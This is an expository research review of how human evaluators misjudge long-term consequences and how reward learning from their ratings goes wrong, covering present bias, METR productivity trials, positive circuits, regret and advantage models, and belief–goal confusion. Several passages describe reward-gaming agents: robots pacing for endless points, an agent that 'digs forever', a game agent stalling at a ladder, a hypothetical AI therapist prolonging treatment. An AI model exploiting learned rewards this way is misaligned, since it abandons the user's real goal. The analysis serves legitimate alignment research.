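*Present bias* means giving extra weight to what happens now. The usual model multiplies the value of everything later by an additional factor, say 0.3. In the previous section's example, the quick patch was worth +2 now and −5 later, and the thorough repair −1 now and +4 later. A person with this bias who faces the fault today values the patch at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the repair at −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so she picks the patch. If she instead rates the options for a fault she expects next month, the factor applies to all four numbers, making the patch worth −0.9 and the repair +0.9. Her rating therefore depends on when she gives it, even if she foresees every consequence correctly.

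Present bias is, strictly speaking, a matter of preference, but it becomes a problem of foresight when people have to predict their own behaviour. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American gyms. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. The most natural explanation is that they had expected to go more often. Present bias can thus make people overrate whatever is easy and pleasant when they judge in the moment, and demanding advice that they won't follow when they are planning.

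People in the studies described so far mostly underestimate later effects, but they tend to overestimate how much events will affect their own feelings. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university granted or refused them tenure. They expected a refusal to make them much unhappier than it had made former colleagues who had been refused. An evaluator with this bias will overrate actions that promise a triumph and underrate those that risk a disappointment, such as blunt criticism of someone's novel. The size of the bias is disputed. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that part of it comes from the questions, because people predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers then measure how they feel in general.

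These studies show that people's errors in foreseeing effects depend on the kind of action, and such errors can harm learning from human evaluations only when they vary this way. None of the studies collected ratings for training an AI system, and together they don't establish a single general bias of a known size.

### What students think they have learned

The United States Air Force Academy has both a large set of ratings and a good measure of what happened later, which is a rare combination. It assigns students to professors at random, so strong students can't choose the popular ones. All sections of introductory calculus follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. Each professor marks one question for the whole course, so professors can't mark their own students more generously. Students must later take courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering, even if they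 disliked it.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the academy's records on 10,534 students and 421 teachers. They estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' results in the calculus course and on the same students' results in later courses. Professors' rankings in the students' evaluations had a correlation of +0.36 with their rankings by effect on calculus results and −0.31 with their rankings by effect on later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh in calculus results.

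This evidence suggests that students overrate teaching that helps them on the next exam and underrate teaching that helps them a year later. An AI tutor trained on such ratings would learn to teach to the test.

This result is weaker than it first looks. The effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raises results by about 5% of a standard deviation, in calculus or in later courses. Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between the professors' two rankings, but the covariance in their statistical model implies a correlation of about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The safer conclusion is that good calculus results are little guide to how well a professor prepares students for later courses. The finding about evaluations is somewhat better supported. All six evaluation questions they report had a negative relationship with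 later results, three at the 5% significance level and three at the 10% level.

The students also may not have been trying to predict later effects. One item on the form asked how effective the instructor was in "facilitating my learning in the course", and a student could answer that accurately without knowing anything about next year's engineering courses. In that case, the university makes a mistake if it treats the answer as a measure of lasting quality. Developers make the same mistake when they ask whether a reply is helpful and then train on the answer as if it covered everything the reply leads to.

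An experiment in Harvard physics classes shows that people can misjudge even how much they have already learned. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students to either lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or active classes with the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, the lecture students agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", and a repeat of the experiment the next semester gave the same results. Nearly 150 undergraduates took part. A likely explanation is that students felt confused when they had to work things out, and mistook the ease of following a smooth lecture for understanding.

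Other studies of how much students feel they learn have mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, which fits the Harvard result. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which each student tried both formats, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that such advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. They also mention that the subject matter could explain the difference. If experience does help, the bias is partly due to a lack of it, and developers could reduce the bias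 by choosing experienced evaluators.

### Programmers and their AI tools

Experienced programmers misjudged how AI would affect their speed in a trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed.

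They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although they could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. The 34 economists forecast a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists forecast 38%.

The same developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they misjudged the difference that AI would make, and an evaluator's preference between two actions depends on the difference between them.

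Developers' work experience explains this fairly well. A developer finds out how long each task took, but not how long it would have taken the other way, so years of experience teach her a lot about how long tasks take and almost nothing about how long the alternative would take. Most people who rate an AI system's action are in the same position, because they aren't shown what the alternative would have led to.

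The 19% figure does not measure the effect of current AI. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the estimated time saved with AI was 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers, though both ranges of uncertainty included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

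In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as Opus 4.6 users got in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures progress between models, not the total benefit of using AI.

The gap between belief and measurement may have narrowed because the tools improved to match what people already believed about them. It is harder to tell whether people have become better judges. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people using AI are tempted to take on tasks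 that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard nobody would otherwise have built. A rating based on how much got done would overestimate the value of those tasks.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

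### When experts are right

Some human forecasts can still be trusted. Firefighters, chess masters and experienced nurses often judge a situation correctly at a glance. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts like these, wrote a joint article in 2009 to find out where they disagreed. They agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had a long time to learn it, with prompt, clear feedback.

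Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because the signs are real and the test result soon confirms or corrects their guess. Weather forecasters have even better feedback, since they find out the next day whether it rained. When American forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Long-range political forecasting is difficult because causes are hard to separate and results arrive years later, when forecasters can easily explain away their mistakes. Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 intelligent, well-informed experts over two decades and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules were more accurate.

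People can learn to predict better, though. In forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues gave volunteers about an hour of training in reasoning with probabilities. The trained volunteers made more accurate forecasts than the untrained ones, and working in teams improved accuracy further. The best forecasters stayed good from one year to the next, so their success was not just luck. These results are evidence against the more pessimistic reading of the psychological research. But the questions had definite answers, usually within a year, and the forecasters saw their scores. The results don't show that an hour's training would help someone predict how a chatbot's reply will affect a student's writing months later, if the person making the prediction never learns the outcome.

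### What makes a forecast trustworthy

Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to evaluators. An evaluator must have learned how actions like the one she is rating turned out, often enough and soon enough to connect the result with the action. The beer game shows that she must also be able to separate the action's effects from other events. Otherwise she learns the wrong lesson, as players did when they blamed fickle customers for swings that their own orders had caused.

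An evaluator also needs feedback on the alternatives. The METR developers had excellent feedback on one option at a time but still misjudged how the options compared. An evaluator who always rejects thorough repairs is even worse off, because she gets no feedback on them.

Someone whose answers to one kind of question can be trusted is therefore not necessarily reliable on another. A programmer may be excellent at judging whether code will run tomorrow but poor at judging whether colleagues will still understand it in three years. Kahneman and Klein stress that her confidence doesn't show which judgment to trust, because people can feel equally sure in both cases.

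An evaluator's track record is a better guide, as long as her errors are compared between kinds of action. Suppose she overestimates quick patches by four points and underestimates thorough repairs by four points. If she rates equal numbers of each, her average error is zero and she looks perfectly calibrated, yet she will choose the patch whenever the repair is better by less than eight points.

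By these standards, a contractor who spends a few minutes on the two replies to the student in January, the finished essay and the set of questions, can judge the prose but is in a poor position to say which reply will better prepare the student for the June exam. A teacher who has watched twenty classes go from January essays to June exams can judge that much better, at least for students who wrote their essays themselves. Her experience is mostly with such students, because until recently very few could have asked a chatbot to write an essay.

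## What a rating stands for: present reward or expected future

Suppose an experienced teacher rates the chatbot's replies to the student in January and correctly foresees how each would affect the exam in June. Training on her ratings can still go wrong because it relies on an assumption about what she was rating. She may have judged the reply alone, the whole conversation so far, or everything she expects to follow. If her ratings already include future effects and the software adds up the ratings over many steps, it counts the same effects repeatedly.

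### Training an agent by praise

Researchers ran into this problem when people began training agents live. A person watches the agent and presses one key for reward and another for punishment, which the software records as +1 and −1. A reward model fitted to these key presses then supplies the agent's reward. The designer still has to choose the discount factor γ.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, while five of six earlier projects with human trainers set it between 0.7 and 0.9. The sixth used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value. Knox and Stone's own earlier method, TAMER, set γ to 0, so the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

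Their explanation starts with people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave mostly reward.

### Positive circuits

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, five steps from a door, and should leave as quickly as possible. Its trainer gives it one point for each step towards the door and nothing for a step away. These ratings are sensible, and a robot that always takes the higher-rated action walks straight out.

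Now suppose the robot maximises the sum of its ratings without discounting. Walking out earns five points and ends the task. Pacing back and forth earns one point every two steps indefinitely, so the robot never leaves. Knox and Stone named this the *positive circuits* problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour whose ratings add up to more than zero.

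Only steep discounting keeps the robot from pacing instead of leaving. In the corridor, pacing is worth more than leaving whenever γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.99, a robot one step from the door can expect about 50 points from pacing, so even a 40-point bonus for going through the door would not make it leave.

Knox and Stone tested the idea on a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took reward models from 19 people who had trained such cars and let new agents maximise the predicted reward at different values of γ. All 19 models led to the worst result the test allowed at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. All 19 agents collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, although they drove worse. But the trainers had worked with agents that used γ = 0, and may have adapted their ratings to those agents.

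In a second experiment, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a maze of 30 squares. Each person trained with one of five values of γ from the start, with seven to ten people per value. Success fell as γ rose. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit. Trainers whose robots used a high γ adapted, and most of them punished more than they rewarded. One wrote that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of all the trainers who mainly punished still created a positive circuit.

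Trainers could avoid the problem by giving only punishment. The agent would then try to end the task as soon as possible, and it might head for a pit if one were closer than the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone instead put the robot back at the start when it reached the goal, so it could keep earning reward. In the corridor, the robot then earns one point per step by repeatedly walking to the door, but only half a point per step by pacing. In the maze, this change made training about equally successful at every γ below 1.

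Agents that gave weight to future reward also learned more. After training, the researchers blocked the usual route to the goal, and 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way. Only 2 of 26 did so at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, and none did at lower values. The agents with γ = 0.99 had apparently learned where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned which moves people liked.

The maze was small enough for the software to update its estimate for every square 40 times per step. Agents in large worlds mostly have to update estimates for nearby situations. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, the agents did worse, probably because generous ratings made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones. They therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use. An agent with γ = 0 treats each rating as an action value, which works well if people's ratings already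 account for future consequences.

### The same action, a different rating

People's ratings also depend on what they have come to expect of the agent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked through the green squares, took a needlessly long detour, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (treat). They gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

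MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such ratings behave like an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of the action − value of acting as usual.

Suppose a dog can choose among three actions with values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 if the dog nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −1 if it nearly always chooses the best. A good action's advantage shrinks to zero as the action becomes a habit. This would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on, although they may just be getting tired.

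The experiment shows that ratings depend on the agent's habits, but it supports the exact formula less well. The formula predicts a rating of about zero for a dog that repeats its usual detour, and a lower rating for a good dog that gets worse. People gave the repeated detour the lowest average rating, though the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

In COACH, the researchers' training method, a positive rating makes the agent's last action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the rating's size. The method does not add ratings up. The researchers proved that if the ratings equal the advantage, this process settles on a policy that no small change would improve. One of them used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each.

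TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours. In one demonstration, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still, and later gave it a single reward for staying. That single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying would have made the robot more likely to stay.

If ratings work this way, they also go out of date. A rater may praise a clumsy attempt only because it was better than the previous ones. A developer who reuses that rating after the system has improved would then be rewarding clumsy behavior.

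### What people compare when they compare clips

RLHF mostly uses comparisons rather than ratings, but comparisons raise the same question. Christiano and colleagues modeled people's choices between clips using the sum of the rewards inside each clip, known as the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people do not choose this way.

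The corridor shows why. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each step until the robot leaves. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely choose the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people choose by *regret*, which is how much a clip's actions lose compared with acting as well as possible. If every action has a certain result,

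regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the return to be expected from a situation if the agent acts well from then on. Five steps from the door, V* is −5. The clip that approaches the door has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces return in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, people choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

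When results are uncertain, regret depends on the expected result of each action, not on luck. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, although the same clip scores very high under partial return.

When Knox and colleagues collected people's choices between clips from a simple delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to behaviour that fitted people's interests better. In theory, unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward function whose best policies are the right ones, while choices based on partial return may not be. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and refusing it gives 0. Someone who compares these outcomes without error prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing. Their choices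 are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the gamble is only worth taking if the prize is more than 10.

Partial return is still useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that it is a simpler basis for learning a reward function. The regret model also assumes that people know which actions are best and does not account for errors in their forecasts. Knox and colleagues admit that this assumption is less true where people lack expertise.

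### When an advantage is used as a reward

If people choose by regret and the software assumes partial return, the numbers it learns are not rewards. They are estimates of the *optimal advantage*, Q* − V*, which compares an action with the best one available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens when an agent maximises their sum. In the corridor, the numbers are:

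| | Step towards the door | Step away | One step each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Half the advantage, plus 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mistake does no harm when the advantages are exact. The best action in every situation scores zero, so the agent can't total more than zero by going in a loop, and it still does best by walking out.

The generous trainer's ratings, in the last row, rank the two steps correctly, but the added 1 gives each round of pacing a positive total. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal such a constant. If the constant is too low, every further step loses points, and the agent may quit a task it should continue.

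Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. Adding up the learned advantages worked as well as taking the action with the highest advantage in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could find a loop whose advantages added up to more than zero. A partial remedy is to include steps from after the task ends in the clips. These steps always have a reward of zero, which helps to set the scale.

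Interpreting ratings as advantages offers a new way to understand how developers train chatbots. According to Knox and colleagues, the software behind systems such as ChatGPT treated each reply as if it ended the conversation, which means setting γ to 0. Ignoring the rest of the conversation would be strange if a rating were a reward, but it makes sense if a rating is an advantage, because the evaluator has then already accounted for what follows and the software only has to choose the best reply.

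Training a chatbot this way doesn't encourage it to repeat the same actions to collect points, but it also wouldn't correct a teacher who is wrong about June. Developers who want a model to plan over many turns might start adding up such ratings, and the positive circuits could return.

### Means that become ends

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a third account of what people compare. They suggest that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

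score = rewards in the clip + V(end).

Here V is the evaluator's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. But software that assumes partial return can infer the wrong rewards even if V is correct. Suppose one action earns 0 now and leads to a situation worth 1, while another earns 0.5 now and leads to a situation worth −1. Their scores are 1 and −0.5, so the evaluator rightly prefers the first action. If the data contain many pairs like this, the software wrongly assigns the first action the higher immediate reward.

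In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much damage this can do. They measured a policy by its average reward per step. The *relative value* of a situation is the expected sum of all later rewards, with that average subtracted from each.

Their main example has three situations, which we can turn into a story with invented figures. A prospector searches for about 100 days until he finds a promising spot. He digs there for a day, which has a reward of −1. The next day he takes out the gold, which has a reward of 100, and then he starts searching again. Each round takes about 102 days and has a total reward of 99, an average of 0.97 a day. If we set the relative value of searching at zero, the relative value of digging is about 97 and that of taking out the gold is about 99. Digging is unpleasant in itself, but its value is nearly as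 high as that of taking out the gold because the gold comes next.

Suppose the learned reward is 95% true reward and 5% relative value. A day of digging then scores 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9, and the gold still scores about 100. An agent that follows the prospector's routine averages about 1.0 a day on this scale. An agent that digs forever and never takes out the gold averages 3.9, even though its true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible result. With these figures, any share of relative value above about 2% makes endless digging score higher than the routine.

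Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with the worst policy, however small the share is, if the prize is large enough and the wait for the next chance is long enough. They also show that the mixture of reward and value arises when people compare longer clips by bootstrapped return but the software assumes they use partial return. If people instead compare single steps from the same situation, the learned reward is the relative value plus a constant.

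An exact advantage does no harm as a reward because it subtracts the value of the situation the agent was already in, so the agent gains nothing by staying somewhere promising. A reward that contains value does so much harm because it rewards the agent again for every day it stays there.

Something similar happened in practice with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward favours these short successes, the AI therapist could keep asking for one more minute and never cure anyone, because the rewards would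 end once a cured patient stopped coming.

The danger is greatest when success is rare and the agent can repeat a promising step without limit. The proofs cover only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards will seldom be such a neat mixture. They also expect the therapist's developers to notice and fix the fault, but think another promising step might then take its place.

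### Separating goals from beliefs

Software could avoid this confusion by learning the reward and the evaluator's expectations separately. Marklund and Van Roy identify conditions under which this is possible, even if the expectations are wrong.

The neighbour's choices in spring don't reveal whether he misjudges the effect of stripping an apple tree's blossom or cares little about later harvests. He could instead compare the records of two trees that ended up in the same condition, one that yielded 0, 6 and 10 kilograms and one that yielded 3, 4 and 5. His beliefs about the future apply equally to both trees, so he chooses by the recorded harvests alone, and he prefers the first. The software can learn from such choices that he values later apples too, and then infer from his choices in spring that he underestimates what stripped trees will yield. If it knows more about trees than he does,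 it can use its own forecast to pursue his goal, and strip the blossom.

Marklund and Van Roy's proof makes two assumptions about the evaluator:

1. Some reward function describes her preferences between endless futures.
2. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. She imagines every future by the same rules, and she believes that a clip's influence on events eventually fades.

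Some reward function r and estimate V then reproduce all her choices between clips. Any such pair is sufficient, because its r ranks futures as she does, however wrong her beliefs are.

One test used two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 25-square grid. One evaluator mistakenly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the software recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was slower when expectations were large compared with rewards, and faster when both clips in a comparison ended on the same square.

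These simulated evaluators followed the bootstrapped formula exactly, and real people may not. If people judge an action by what they wrongly believe it does instead of what the clip shows, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals. This limitation is serious because evidence from the virtual dog and the delivery game suggests that people's ratings are closer to advantages. Marklund and Van Roy say that adding a term for the value of the starting situation would extend their model to the form of regret that uses the results shown in the clip.

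The method also needs clips that show the results people care about. If every clip is a conversation from January, none contains an exam result. The evaluator's concern for the exam can then affect her choices only through her forecast, so the software cannot separate how much the exam matters to her from what she expects a reply to do.

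## How mistaken beliefs are learned as goals

Software that can't separate what a person wants from what she believes usually attributes her feedback entirely to what she wants. If she is wrong about the world, the software learns a goal she never had.

### A safe shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a shop in five minutes along a canal or in nine minutes by road. The canal path is perfectly safe. The evaluator wants quick deliveries and subtracts one point for every minute a trip takes. She would also subtract 70 points if the robot fell into the water, and she believes this happens on one canal trip in ten. She therefore values the canal path at −5 − 7 = −12 and the road at −9, and by the Bradley–Terry formula she prefers the road about 95% of the time.

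The software has the correct facts about the path and assumes that she has them too. In its model, the only difference between the routes is that the road takes four minutes longer. A 95% preference requires a difference of three points, so the software infers that she gains 0.75 points from each extra minute, which is the opposite of what she wants.

Learning long trips as a goal does more harm than copying her choice, which would add four minutes to each trip to this shop. A robot with that goal will also choose the slowest route in a town with no canals, and if it plans well enough, it will drive in circles and never deliver anything.

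The harm is smaller if the reward model can represent a better explanation of the ratings. With a separate term for being near water, it could fit the same ratings with −1 for each minute and −7 for the canal path. The robot would then avoid canals but hurry everywhere else. The canal ratings fit both explanations equally well, so the developers would need ratings of other routes to tell them apart.

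People can underrate or overrate an action because of a false belief. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. A user who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for sensibly staying out of the hardwood living room. Another user, who thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time, may give it a high rating when it is stuck there.

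### Changing beliefs but not the goal

Researchers had mostly assumed that mistaken beliefs of this kind affect people's feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. The participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to cross a grid of 72 squares to reach a cookie without falling into a hole.

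The goal stayed the same, but the researchers varied what people believed about the ground. Each participant's maps showed either dry grass or ice. Participants then received one of two messages at random. One described stable ground with completely safe edges, and the other described slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that made Elfie stop and plan again. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the results whether the message was true.

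The researchers measured how far each person's feedback favoured the best routes for slippery ground over the best routes for stable ground. They then used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the message into a part that works through the perceived risk of slipping and a part that does not. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Effect of the warning compared with the reassurance | Grass | Ice |
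|---|---|---|
| Rise in perceived risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Shift in feedback for each unit of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Shift in feedback through perceived risk | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Remaining shift in feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Adding the last two rows shows that the message shifted feedback by about one standard deviation on both grass and ice, a large effect for a few lines of text. The effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections is unlikely to solve the problem.

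Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the trial is good evidence that the messages changed the feedback. It is harder to say how much of the change came from beliefs. A single answer on a five-point scale is a rough measure of what someone believes, which might explain why so much of the effect falls in the last row. The researchers tried to describe the ground without telling people what to do, but one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", so some participants may have treated the messages as instructions.

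About 81% of participants were undergraduates, and nearly all were from Arizona State University. The contrast between completely safe and extremely slippery ground is also starker than in most real misconceptions. Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the feedback, so the study doesn't show how large a learner's errors would have been.

Watching Elfie walk safely along an edge would probably have corrected some people's beliefs. But the researchers point out that a cautious evaluator may never let an agent try the action that would prove her wrong, which is the hot stove effect again.

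### Beliefs about the agent

An evaluator who understands the world perfectly can still misjudge an action because she is wrong about the agent. The action value Q* assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, but real agents often don't. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that can't quite reproduce the demonstrated path, or that drives badly afterwards, may go over the edge.

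In a simpler version of the problem, a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky action leads to a second choice that earns 1 point if the agent gets it right and loses 1 if the agent gets it wrong. If the agent gets it right 40% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. An evaluator who assumes that the agent never makes mistakes values it at +1 and recommends it. An evaluator can also err by underestimating the agent. If the agent gets it right 80% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.6, but an evaluator who thinks the agent gets it right only 30% of the time will reject it.

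Dandekar and colleagues therefore changed the regret model of the previous section so that people judge an action by how well it would turn out if the agent then behaved as they imagine it would, rather than as a perfect agent would. Beliefs are ideal if training on the resulting preferences produces the best policy. They prove a limit on the loss that depends on how far an evaluator's beliefs are from this ideal, starting with the case where she is wrong about one action in one situation. In their simulations, beliefs close to the ideal usually gave the best results, and assuming a perfect agent was often worse.

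They also tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. When they used priming to change people's impressions of what the agent could do, people's preferences changed by a statistically significant amount.

An evaluator would find the ideal hard to reach even if she tried, because it depends on how the agent will behave after training, and she has only seen how it behaves before training. Dandekar and colleagues treat the ideal as a theoretical reference point and don't suggest that developers calculate it. Evaluators should assume a perfect agent only when they can give unlimited preferences without error and the agent can learn any policy.

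### Inferring goals and beliefs together

If ratings depend on both goals and beliefs, software could try to infer both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) set out an early version of the task, which was to learn what an agent wants, how it thinks the world works, and how the world really works. Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, works from ordinary people's ratings and takes the real workings of the world as given:

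1. The robot produces a random set of behaviours, and a person rates each one.
2. The software guesses the person's goals and her beliefs about what each action does. From these it works out how she would expect a good robot to behave.
3. It predicts high ratings for behaviour that matches her expectations and low ratings for behaviour that doesn't.
4. It adjusts both guesses until its predictions fit her ratings.

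Gong and Zhang first tested this on simulated people who rated a robot on a grid of 49 squares. One square carried a large reward and another a large penalty. Some of the simulated people believed that the "up" and "down" commands were swapped. If such a person wants the robot at the top, she will praise it for using "down". Software that assumes she understands the commands will infer that she wants it at the bottom. The two methods that made this assumption learned roughly the opposite of the true rewards. GeReL got the pattern right, with about half the error of the other two methods. The results were similar for people who had all four directions mixed up.

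The researchers then tested GeReL with people and a coffee-fetching robot. In the rain, the robot can either get wet or use an umbrella, which might make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a plain mobile one. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants thought it was more likely to. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. GeReL recovered this difference in preference from their ratings, while the version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct inferred the reverse.

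This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 12 people in each group gave usable answers, and the differences in belief (p = 0.047) and preference (p = 0.027) were only moderately significant.

Even if the software correctly infers an evaluator's goals and beliefs, it still has to decide how the robot should behave. A robot that takes the safe canal path will look reckless to an evaluator who thinks the path is dangerous. Gong and Zhang suggest telling her about her mistake, or having the robot do what she expects where that is feasible.

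### Money or love

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate people's goals from their errors. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns those goals into actions, including her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. It proves that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

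Their poker example shows how two very different pairs can produce the same action. Alice has a very strong hand that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She can call, so that they compare cards, or fold. She calls. Suppose that whoever wins the comparison gains $100 from the other, and that folding changes nothing:

| What Alice wants | Her estimate of her chance of winning | What calling is worth to her |
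|---|---|---|
| To win money | 90%, judging by the cards | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = +80 |
| To let Bob win, because she wants to seduce him | 10%, judging by Bob's confidence | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = +80 |

The two goals are exact opposites, and so are the two beliefs, so both pairs predict her decision equally well. A forum post by one of the researchers, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. Either pair is enough for prediction, but an assistant meant to help Alice has to identify the right one. If it learns that Bob has the winning hand, it should tell her to fold in the first case and to call in the second.

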